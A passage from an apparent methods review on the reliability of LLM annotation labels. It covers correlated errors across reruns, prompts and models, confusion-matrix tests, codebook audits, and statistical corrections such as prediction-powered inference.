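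On the balanced split, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten labels were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent labels. The table shows four of the models with the benchmark's own prompt. The values for other numbers of labels are extrapolated from the ten collected.

| Model | ρ | Worth of 3 labels | Of 10 | Of 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
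| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.878 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The correlation had no clear relation to model size. Across all 42 combinations of model, prompt and split, a researcher who treated the ten labels as independent would typically get a standard error 2.7 times too small. The models' own difficulty ratings explained little of the correlation, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy.

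Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses. Pooling the two groups would inflate ρ, because an accurate model labels one group yes and the other no, and this difference would look like consistency within texts. For the same reason, Fleiss' kappa across reruns cannot replace ρ.

### Why assuming independence hides errors

The binomial model underestimated the total error rate, ε₀ + ε₁, in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false-yes rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The first table above shows why. If labels were independent, a negative text would almost never get ten yeses, so the binomial model treats every text with ten yeses as a true positive. Its estimated error rates are therefore very low, and its estimated share of positives shifts to fit the data.

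The beta-binomial model did better, but it still underestimated the total error rate in 26 of the 42 settings. On the balanced split, its intervals for the false-yes rate contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings. However, those intervals averaged 53 points wide, compared with 4 points for the binomial model, so they are of little use for choosing a prompt.

The model also needs at least five labels per text to estimate ρ reliably, because with four, two different sets of error rates can fit the same data equally well. Even with enough labels, it is inaccurate when ρ is very high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25 points and ρ of 0.90, it underestimated the total by about 19 points. When every text gets the same label every time, the repeated labels can't distinguish consistent mistakes from consistently correct labels.

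An LLM's labels alone cannot show that it is wrong more often than right. In seven settings, all using the prompt without the reference answer, the LLMs labeled incorrect responses "yes" at least as often as correct ones, and the fitted model ranked the items backwards. Giving the fitted model human labels for 10% of items greatly improved its estimate of the share of positives, but not its classification of individual items.

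### Voting over reruns

A majority vote over reruns helps only with texts whose labels change between runs. In the invented data, run B correctly labeled 26 of the 200 texts that run A got wrong. If voting over many runs corrected all 26, accuracy would rise from 80.0% to 82.6%.

Zhang and Martinez simulated the effect with 250 items, a false-yes rate of 15% and a false-no rate of 10%.

| Intraclass correlation | Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a vote of ten |
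|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The argument for voting over reruns depends on the first row, and none of the 21 settings on the balanced split had a correlation below 0.50. Voting across prompts has more variation to draw on because the wording changes, but it also keeps any errors the prompts share.

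These figures come from judging whether answers match, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that the correlations transfer to coding social or political texts. Evidence from political texts suggests that voting would often help even less there. In the ten reruns by Nakamura and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B changed its label at least once on only about 1–2% of texts, so a vote would have almost nothing to correct. GPT-OSS-20B was much less steady, but its changes were concentrated on texts that the human coders also disagreed about, where it isn't clear which label a vote should produce.

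### Texts that divide people

Ambiguous texts, mistaken reference labels and model bias can all make an error recur across runs. If ambiguity is the cause, careful human coders should disagree on those texts too.

Nakamura and colleagues have the best evidence that ambiguity plays a role. In their seven most reliable studies, models disagreed with one another much more on texts that split the human coders. The same pattern held in the seven studies where the coders agreed least (a Gini impurity of 0.239 against 0.085). The paper's 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on texts that split the coders.

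Another test compared each model with one of the three human coders. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed and on 66% when they disagreed. Because there were only two labels, that coder was always in the majority when the other two disagreed, so the models matched the human majority on about two-thirds of these texts, compared with half expected from guessing.

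Nakamura and colleagues tested whether prompts disagree on the same texts by switching six parts of the prompt on and off in every combination, giving 64 prompts per study. The parts were a role, the topic definition, the classification rules, the label wording, a description of the paper and data, and a cue to reason step by step. They ran this test only on the seven open models. The Gini impurities in the table cover the seven more reliable studies.

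| Model | Gini across 64 prompts: coders agree | Coders split | Label changed in ten reruns: coders agree | Coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 11.9% | 15.0% |

Six of the seven models were significantly more sensitive to the prompt on texts that divided the coders. Mistral 7B, the oldest, was about equally unstable on all texts, which seems to reflect a weak model more than a response to ambiguity. Gemma 3 27B was almost as consistent across reruns on the texts that divided the coders as on the others, but changing the prompt changed its labels more often on the divisive texts. A very repeatable model gives the same reading of an ambiguous text every time, so if that reading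 differs from the reference label, it looks like a firm error.

Some of the 64 prompts leave out the definition or the rules, so some of the variation comes from giving the model a vaguer task rather than from rewording the same instruction. Adding the classification rules raised agreement with the coders more than adding any other part did, but only by about three points.

Clearer rules can also reduce the disagreement. The revised codebook that raised agreement among the coders brought several recent models' alpha with the coders up to between 0.54 and 0.64, though Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse. When Wei and colleagues added expert rules for borderline papers, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 83.2%, but the share of papers with the same answer in all three runs barely changed (93.9% to 95.1%). The rules mostly replaced consistent wrong answers with consistent right ones. The measured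 gain is somewhat too high if the experts refined their rules on the same papers used to test them.

Nakamura and two coauthors coded the texts themselves, without training or discussion, using codebooks that GPT-5.5 helped draft from the published articles. A trained team with the original codebooks would probably have disagreed less, so the study may overstate how much ambiguity a well-run project faces. Its measures also detect only the texts on which models or prompts differ. If all 13 models shared a bias, they would agree on the texts it affected, and those texts would look easy.

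### Errors that several models share

Wei and colleagues examined whether models fail on the same texts. They had five models sort 417 papers by underlying asset, option type and modelling approach, three times each, and counted the runs in which none of a model's labels matched the experts'. The failures fell on the same papers across all five models. They were occasional for assets and option types and much more common for modelling approach, which has eight overlapping categories.

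Wei and colleagues conclude that the abstracts are ambiguous, and the pattern across tasks fits that. But they compare the models with one set of expert labels and do not report whether a second expert would have struggled with the same papers. Shared model bias or mistaken reference labels would produce the same pattern. For option types, simple keyword matching found at least one of the experts' labels for 94.2% of papers, more than any of the models (84.9% to 92.7%). So the models failed on some abstracts that supported the expected label, unless the experts also followed keywords too closely.

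*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides stronger evidence of shared errors. It compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All five models rated essays, dialogues and answers against the same written criteria.

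For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with graded ratings, 84 in all, and compared them with the three LLM judges' 252 verdicts on the same items. They estimated the overlap expected by chance from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeat its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
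|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

This baseline matters because LLM judges that all mark harshly would often agree by chance. The overlap is well above that level, and it persisted when the judges reasoned for longer and when larger models from the same companies replaced them.

Ambiguity could account for many of Jev's confident errors. Of the 72 on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so ambiguity does not explain all of them.

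The essays by English learners are clearer evidence of shared bias. The three LLM judges matched the human label on only 14% to 30% of the ratings. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters on 51.4%, and another model, the Decider, reached 51.0% in one of its formats. Since a model could predict the human ratings about as well as a person could, noise in the labels doesn't fully explain the LLM judges' lower agreement. However, nearly half of the labels depended on how the study rounded the raters' average, so the exact figures are less certain.

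Rao and Callison-Burch list these possible causes: over-literal reading, rating conventions that the written criteria left out, similar training, reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement among raters. They conclude that their data cannot distinguish among these causes. Similar training is plausible in at least one case, since the code that prepared the Decider's training data used a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of it. Whatever the cause, a jury that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

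### Dividing errors between the task and the model

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. They call errors that come from ambiguity in the task "systematic" and errors specific to an annotator or model "random". By these definitions, a model that misreads one category the same way in every run would make "random" errors, although its error is systematic in the usual statistical sense.

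The method applies to ordered categories. It separates boundary errors, which land one step from the reference label, from conceptual errors, which land two or more steps away. New human coders then label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. For each type of error, if the humans' error rate is H and the model's is M,

task-driven error = M × H/(H + M),

and the rest of M is specific to the model. If the coders err on 20% of texts and the model on 40%, the formula assigns 13.3 points to the task and 26.7 to the model.

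On four education datasets, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part of the error attributed to the task changed by less than one point. That part also stayed mostly unchanged across different prompting strategies, including a majority vote of five answers. They interpreted these results as support for the method and as a sign of how much improving prompts can reduce errors.

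Much of that stability comes from the formula itself. If the model in the example improved from 40% errors to 30%, the task-driven part would fall only from 13.3 to 12.0 points, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula uses only error rates, so it ignores whether the coders and the model erred on the same texts. If each erred on 20%, it would assign 10 points to the task whether their errors overlapped completely or not at all. The human sample was also small, with 20 texts per task in the main results. The split roughly indicates how hard a task is, but it can't show which errors are due to ambiguity.

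A more direct check is to have two new coders label a sample of the texts that the model got wrong in every run, without seeing the model's label or the reference label. If they disagree with each other, the text or the coding rule is probably ambiguous. If both choose the model's label, the reference label is suspect, and if both choose the reference label, the model is probably at fault. The sample should also include some texts that the model always got right. This makes it harder for the coders to guess why they are seeing a text, and it can reveal mistakes that the model and the original coders share.

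## Whether the direction of errors persists across prompts and models

In all three invented runs, most misclassified Oppose texts were labeled Neutral, and the reworded prompt in run C made this error more common without changing its direction. A claim that errors persist can therefore mean that the same confusions appear, that they appear at the same rates, or that they fall on the same texts. A researcher who only wants to warn readers which way the labels lean needs the same confusions, while one who plans to reuse error rates measured under another prompt or model needs the same rates. Confusion matrices can test both, but testing whether errors fall on the same texts requires the individual labels.

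### A baseline for specific confusions

A large cell in a confusion matrix doesn't always point to a specific confusion. A model that overuses Neutral will put many Oppose texts there, and many Support texts too. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues separate the two explanations with a fixed-margin test in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). For one model, it works as follows:

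1. Keep only the errors, each with its reference label and the wrong label it received.
2. Record how many errors each reference label has, and how often each label appears as a wrong answer. These totals are the margins.
3. Shuffle the wrong labels among the errors at random while keeping both sets of totals fixed. No text may receive its own reference label, because it would then no longer be an error.
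4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and record every cell each time.
5. For each cell, take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a count at least as large as the real one.

Holm's correction then allows for the number of cells, which is 90 with ten labels.

Run A has 60 errors on Support texts, 90 on Oppose and 50 on Neutral. Its wrong labels are Support 40 times, Oppose 30 times and Neutral 130 times. Shuffles that keep these totals label about 77 Oppose texts as Neutral on average, and about 10% of shuffles label 80 or more that way. The actual count of 80 is close to what the model's many errors on Oppose texts and its general tendency to choose Neutral would produce. That tendency still inflates the estimated neutral share, so errors in an unflagged cell can still bias the estimate.

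The test also has little variation to measure when there are only three labels, because once the totals are fixed, the value of one of the six error cells determines the other five. With ten labels, 71 cells can vary freely.

### Eight confusions among ten human values

Chetvergov and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values that the psychologist Schwartz arranged in a circle, with compatible motives side by side. Twenty models chose the value each text expressed and matched the reference label 68.3% of the time. In 50.9% of the errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on the circle, compared with 24.4% in the shuffles.

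With all models pooled, 16 of the 90 possible confusions were more common than the baseline. Eight of these excesses were also consistently positive from model to model. Six of the eight remained significant whichever of the 11 model families was left out, and the other two remained significant in 10 of the 11 cases. Misreading Tradition as Conformity had the largest excess, at 4.5 times the baseline.

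Some of the confusions run almost entirely one way.

| Confusion | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Universalism concerns the welfare of all people and nature, while Benevolence concerns people close to oneself. The models often mistook texts about Universalism for texts about Benevolence, but seldom the reverse.

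Misclassification rates differed widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of Universalism texts as Benevolence, compared with a pooled rate of 29.5%. Errors between Hedonism and Stimulation look balanced in the table but can be lopsided within a single model. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of Hedonism texts as Stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of Stimulation texts as Hedonism. Models from the same family had error profiles hardly more alike than models from different families (average similarity 0.634 against 0.621), so the confusion matrix of a related model is a poor substitute for measuring one's own model.

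Doubtful reference labels don't seem to explain the result. Two people labelled every text independently and agreed on only 62.4%, but all eight confusions remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both people chose the reference label. The bigger limitation is that the researchers gave every model a single prompt, which listed the names of the values without definitions. The study is therefore good evidence that confusions recur across models, but it doesn't show whether they persist when the prompt is reworded.

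### Shared boundaries, different rates

Results from *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) show how far two models can share a pattern of errors. People sorted sentences from models' solutions to mathematics problems into eight types, and four LLMs then labeled the same sentences using a detailed guidebook. The types include Analyze (working out concepts and relationships), Implement (carrying out calculations) and Verify (checking). The percentages below come from the published matrices, which add up to 7,799 sentences, although the paper gives the total as 7,067.

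| Annotator | Accuracy | Analyze read as Implement | Implement read as Analyze | Most common error on Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 16.0% | 0.6% | Implement (7.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 7.2% | 3.8% | Analyze (13.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9% | 10.6% | 2.6% | Analyze (8.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 10.4% | 3.5% | Implement (10.2%) |

Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the stronger annotators differ from the weaker ones mainly in how often they make errors, not in the types of errors they make. That holds for Analyze sentences, where all four annotators' most common wrong label is Implement, but not for Verify sentences, where the most common wrong label depends on the annotator.

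The net effect also differs between the models. GPT-5 moved 225 sentences from Analyze to Implement and only 15 the other way, while GPT-4.1 moved 101 and 102 respectively. Overall, GPT-5 labelled 310 more sentences Implement than the human annotators did, and GPT-4.1 only 4 more, although the two models were about equally accurate.

Stance labels show a similar split between a stable boundary and an unstable one. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,584 Chinese conversation records labelled favor, against or neutral. The decision model Jev confused favor with against 373 times, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 101 times and GPT-5.6 did so 35 times. Subtracting these from each model's total errors leaves about 702, 609 and 620 errors that involve neutral. The boundary around neutral was therefore about equally hard for all three models, while the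 number of confusions between favor and against varied about tenfold. The models received their instructions and texts in different formats, which may account for part of the gap. The totals also don't show whether the models mislabelled neutral records or wrongly labelled other records as neutral.

### Models that err in opposite directions

Some confusions reverse when the model changes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on six tweet classification tasks. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless tweets and missed 5.1% of hateful ones. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest.

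Kotte calls Zephyr's error pattern leniency and that of Mistral and Qwen overcorrection, but these labels describe the models' behavior on particular tasks better than the models in general. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen also missed a larger share of offensive tweets (31.2% and 26.3%) than the share of non-offensive tweets they wrongly flagged (16.5% and 18.1%). The direction of a model's errors on one task is therefore a weak guide to the direction of its errors on a similar task.

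Kotte ran every model with four prompts: a plain one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a deterministic function, and one that asked for brief reasoning first. The table gives the share of tweets that each pairing of model and prompt put in a category.

| Category (reference share) | Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
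| | Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| | Function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| | Reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Plain | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| | Safety | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| | Function | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| | Reasoning | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

All 12 combinations undercounted opposition to abortion, and Kotte found that the models mostly labelled the missed tweets "none". This is the closest real counterpart to misreading Oppose as Neutral. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled about 78 tweets "against", but 189 had that reference label, so it mislabelled at least about 111 of them (59%).

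The size of the undercount depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 13.6 to 30.4 points for Mistral. Asking for reasoning helped Mistral on this task but hurt Qwen, and no prompt fixed all three models' errors. Mistral and Qwen also overcounted hate speech under every prompt, while Zephyr's estimate was above the reference share under some prompts and below it under others.

Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled the right number of tweets as hate speech only because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. A category's share can therefore hide large errors in both directions. Kotte's prompt-by-prompt figures are mostly shares, so they show which way the totals leaned but not whether every cell of the confusion matrix followed the same pattern. The abortion set also had only 280 tweets on one topic, and the models are small and no longer recent.

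### What happens when only the prompt changes

Few studies report a full confusion matrix for each prompt. One that does, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), had LLMs score 597 drawings from 0 to 5 for a clinical test. All three models pulled scores towards the middle under every prompt tried, most often by turning a 0 into a 1 or a 5 into a 4, but the strength of the pull varied greatly. Adding examples raised the number of top-scoring drawings that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22 to 52, and removing the clinical framing cut that number almost to zero. The study used images rather than texts, and on an ordered scale any error on a 5 is necessarily too low.

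In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 questions about hospital discharge notes with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using a prose prompt, a prompt that asked for quotations first and a questionnaire. Of the 24,523 disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% between "yes" and "no". Most disagreements were therefore about whether a note rules something out or just doesn't mention it.

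The study has no reference labels, so it can show where the unstable boundary is but not which side is wrong. For each note, the models chose a main reason for admission from 47 tags. Changing the prompt altered this tag on about 12% of notes for GPT-5.4 and on 26–32% for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Switching between the two models with the same prompt altered it on 46–48%. Murin had already revised the questionnaire prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two, so the prompt figures are probably a little low.

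The software study by Gupta and colleagues has the most configurations, with 18 combinations of model and prompt run three times each. They counted the errors in each direction among the 7,704 majority labels.

| Reference label | Wrong label | Errors | Share of the reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bug | Not a bug | 609 | 31.6% |
| Outside bug | Own bug | 366 | 19.0% |
| Not a bug | Own bug | 487 | 12.6% |
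| Own bug | Not a bug | 185 | 9.6% |
| Not a bug | Outside bug | 178 | 4.6% |
| Own bug | Outside bug | 50 | 2.6% |

Outside bugs are seven times as likely to be labelled own bugs as own bugs are to be labelled outside bugs. But a general reluctance to use the "outside bug" label would produce much the same table. With the same row and column totals and no specific confusions, about 604 outside bugs would be labelled "not a bug", compared with the 609 observed. This check is rough because the fixed-margin test would shuffle within each configuration.

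The counts also pool all six models and three prompts, so we can't tell from them whether each configuration erred in the same direction. The rates did change between prompts. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 26.2% of outside bugs with the original prompt and 61.7% with the version that dropped a decision rule, though that edit changed more than the wording.

### Which kind of persistence the evidence supports

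| Comparison | Same confusions | Same rates | Same texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Yes | Roughly, except for small or difficult classes | Mostly |
| Rewordings | Probably, but few direct tests | Often not | Partly |
| Models | Often for the largest confusions, with some reversals | No | More than chance predicts |

The small number of labels that change across reruns suggests that confusions are stable. In Gupta and colleagues' study, all three runs agreed on 89.5% of reports on average, and a cell of the confusion matrix can't change by more than the number of texts whose labels changed. The confusion rates are less reliable for outside bugs, the class that most needs checking, because the runs agreed on only 80.1% of them, compared with 94.1% of own bugs and 91.9% of non-bugs.

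Evidence on whether rewordings leave errors on the same texts is mostly indirect. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models from 2023 to early 2025 label toxic content at temperature 0, first with only the name of the category and then with definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. The additions corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. Each task had two labels, so the other 65.2% were the same error on the same text. Errors made with high reported confidence were especially persistent. A plain rewording adds no such information, so it might correct fewer errors, but it could also introduce more new ones.

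The same study gives reason to expect some confusions to persist under any wording, because a model learns a concept of toxicity in training that the definition in the prompt only partly replaces. But giving a model the definition from a different dataset did shift its labels systematically, so a prompt that changes the concept can also change the direction of errors.

Evidence that different models make errors on the same texts is not limited to the judges in the previous section. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Chetvergov and colleagues found that family hardly matters, but they compared whole error profiles rather than answers to individual questions.

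The literature lacks a study that gives several models a set of checked rewordings, runs each more than once and publishes every confusion matrix. Such a study could use Chetvergov and colleagues' design, with prompts in place of models. For each confusion, the researcher would subtract the shuffled average from the real count under each prompt, then use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as Chetvergov and colleagues do, to check whether the difference is consistently positive. With n prompts, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. A single confusion chosen in advance therefore needs at least five prompts to reach the 5% level, and a search through all 90 cells needs at least 11.

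### From a confusion to an unclear coding rule

A confusion that keeps appearing may come from the codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, set out an audit that starts from the confusion matrix and ends with a revised rule. It needs two separate sets of labelled texts, one for diagnosis and one for evaluation:

1. Find the weak classes in the first set, looking for low scores (F1, which combines precision and recall) or a large gap between precision and recall.
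2. Read those classes' rows and columns in the matrix to see which labels they are confused with, and in which direction.
3. Read five to ten texts for each large confusion, next to the written rule, the reference label and the model's label, and decide on the cause.
4. Rewrite a rule only if the same fault in its wording recurs in most of those texts.
5. Test the original and revised codebooks on the second set, with the model and all settings unchanged.

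The third step sorts each confusion into one of four causes. The model is wrong if the written rule clearly supports the reference label. The reference label is suspect if the rule supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different reference labels. The codebook is at fault if the rule is incomplete or contradicts itself. In the fourth case, rewording can't resolve the confusion because someone must first make a new decision about what the concept means.

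Tai and Li tried the audit with Llama 3.3 70B on a codebook of 12 types of political violence in Pakistan. The model correctly classified only 42% of the texts with the reference label "other" and labeled 30% of them "assassination". The rule for "other" described it mainly as whatever fit nowhere else. The rule for assassination included any body found with bullet wounds, without requiring evidence that the victim had been targeted. After the researchers rewrote both rules, F1 on the second set rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other". It also rose from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, whose rule they had not changed, because the model labeled fewer riots "other".

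In another large confusion in the same matrix, the model labeled 24% of government attacks on civilians as attacks on armed groups. This did not lead to a revision because nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. Rewriting the rule to raise the score would have fitted the codebook to inconsistent coding.

In the second codebook, which sorts politicians' statements about European summits, too many statements were labeled "descriptive". One passage classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. Human coders can learn the intended reading through training. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, an LLM has only the text to go on.

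In the audit, Gemma 4 31B had the same trouble as Llama with "other" and "assassination", and the rules rewritten for Llama improved Gemma's labels too. On the summit statements, both models struggled around the same boundaries, but the audit singled out a different class for each. A rule rewritten for Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. A revised rule therefore needs testing on the model that will label the corpus, even if several models shared the confusion it addresses.

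## What unstable labels do to a study's estimates

Even a well-written coding rule leaves some errors, and how much they matter depends on what the researcher calculates from the labels. In the invented data, 30.0% of posts oppose the policy. The estimate is 24.0% in run A, 23.8% in run B, which uses the same prompt, and 20.3% in run C, which uses a reworded prompt. Rerunning the same prompt changed the estimate by 0.2 points, and rewording it changed the estimate by 3.7 points. All three estimates are at least six points too low.

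### Shares

Rerun noise has little effect on a category's share of a large corpus. Between A and B, 28 posts moved into or out of Oppose, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points for its share of 1,000 posts. With the same flip rate in 50,000 posts, the standard deviation would be about 0.05 points, because independent flips average out.

The six-point undercount would not shrink, however large the corpus.

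### Differences between groups

Let s be the model's sensitivity (its recall for Oppose), f its false-positive rate (the share of all other posts that it labels Oppose), and p the true share. The model then labels a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

of the posts Oppose. If two groups have the same s and f, the difference between their predicted shares is (s − f) times the true difference. Run C has s = 61.7% and f = 2.6% (18 of 700 posts), so a true gap of 20 points would look like 11.8 points. Under run A's error rates, it would look like 13.1 points. Both have the right direction but understate the gap.

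If the error rates differ between groups, the labels can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher labels posts from before an election with prompt 1 and posts from after it with the reworded prompt, and true opposition stays at 30% throughout. The share labeled as opposition falls from 24.0% to 20.3%, a highly significant drop with 5,000 posts in each period (z = 4.5). An unannounced model update between the two batches could also create a false change.

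Labelling errors can also reverse a real gap between groups. Suppose 35% of younger people's posts and 30% of older people's posts oppose the policy. The model detects only 45% of the opposing posts by younger people, who use more sarcasm, and 65% of those by older people. With a false-positive rate of 2.6% for both groups, it labels 17.4% of younger people's posts and 21.3% of older people's posts as opposing.

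### Regression coefficients

When the label is a predictor, random error in it weakens its association with the outcome. Fang and colleagues simulated students whose performance rose by 0.50 for each point of goal specificity. The estimated slope was 0.49 with error-free specificity scores and 0.29 with random error added. Adding exactly one point to every score left the slope at 0.49, although it would bias any estimate of the average score by one point.

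If a study uses the Oppose label as a yes/no predictor and the label's errors are unrelated to the outcome, the estimated slope is, on average, the true slope multiplied by a factor. This factor is the share of posts labelled Oppose that are truly Oppose, minus the share of the remaining posts that are truly Oppose. It is 0.76 for run A and 0.77 for run C, so the rewording that moved the Oppose share by 3.7 points would hardly change the slope. Using the average of very many reruns as the predictor would raise run A's factor only to about 0.82, because most of the errors recur across reruns.

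When the label is the outcome, random error that averages zero widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the slope. Rerun noise has this effect when error is measured from the model's average label for each text. Measured against the true label, however, errors in yes/no labels can't average zero for every text, because a mistake on a true yes can only lower the label. Estimated effects therefore shrink even when the errors are unrelated to the other variables.

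Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* how much more directed errors can distort an estimate. They simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new antibiotic, and three annotators who checked the patients' records for adverse reactions. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a reaction was 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
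| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two accurate annotators are further from the truth than the first on one side and well above it on the other.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human raters' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight LLMs scored the same essays, the effect was positive and significant with every model's scores, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) but gave only a modest effect, while Gemma 3 27B's correlated less well (0.65) and gave the largest. A second study, of how Russian state television reports economic news, originally found that officials tend to get credit for good news. Labels from some models reproduced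 this finding, while labels from others suggested that officials tend to get blamed for bad news.

### Correcting a share for misclassification

Solving the equation for q above gives the true share:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Run C labelled 20.3% of posts Oppose. The correction depends entirely on whose error rates go into it.

| Source of the error rates | s | f | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
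| Run C's own matrix | 61.7% | 2.6% | 30.0% |
| Run A's matrix | 70.0% | 4.3% | 24.4% |

The first result matches the truth exactly because the same 1,000 posts supplied both the share and the error rates. With run A's matrix, the correction recovers less than half of the shortfall, and the researcher has no warning because 24.4% looks properly validated. Using one run's matrix to correct another is much safer when both runs use the same prompt. Correcting run B's 23.8% with run A's matrix gives 29.7%.

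A validation applies only to the prompt, model and model version used in it. A drift test that finds no significant change is not enough to justify reusing old error rates.

The formula also magnifies errors, because dividing by s − f turns each point of error in run C's share into 1.7 points in the corrected share. The formula's main advantage is that s and f don't depend on how common the category is, so a researcher can estimate them from a validation set that oversamples Oppose posts. That advantage disappears if the validation posts are easier or harder to classify than those in the corpus. The researcher also can't easily avoid using human labels, because the latent class model that estimates error rates from repeated LLM labels alone gave very wide intervals.

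### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a more robust method that needs no error rates from an earlier validation. The model labels the whole corpus, and people label a small random subset. The estimate is the share of the corpus that the model assigns to the category, plus the average of the human label minus the model label in the subset.

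Suppose the corpus has 50,000 posts and run C's prompt labels 20.3% of them Oppose. People read a random 400 and label 124 Oppose (31.0%), while the model labelled 84 of those 400 Oppose (21.0%). The correction is 10.0 points, so the estimate is 30.3%. For n human labels and N model labels, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V(model − human)/n + V(model)/N),

where V(model − human) is the variance of the difference between the two labels of a text and V(model) is the variance of the model's labels. With these error rates, it is about 3.4 points either way.

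The method makes no assumption about the model's errors, which can be large, lopsided or different from last month's. But it requires the model's labels for the subset to come from the same run as its labels for the corpus. If the researcher compared the 400 human labels with old labels from run A, in which the model labeled about 24.0% of posts Oppose, the correction would be only about 6 points and the estimate about 26.3%. After a change of prompt or model, the researcher can keep the human labels and replace only the model's.

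In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) stress two further conditions. The subset must be a random sample of the corpus, not a set of texts that coders found clear. The model must also be independent of the human labels. If a researcher refines the prompt on the same 400 posts, they will underestimate the model's errors, and the interval will be too narrow.

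### The cost in human labels

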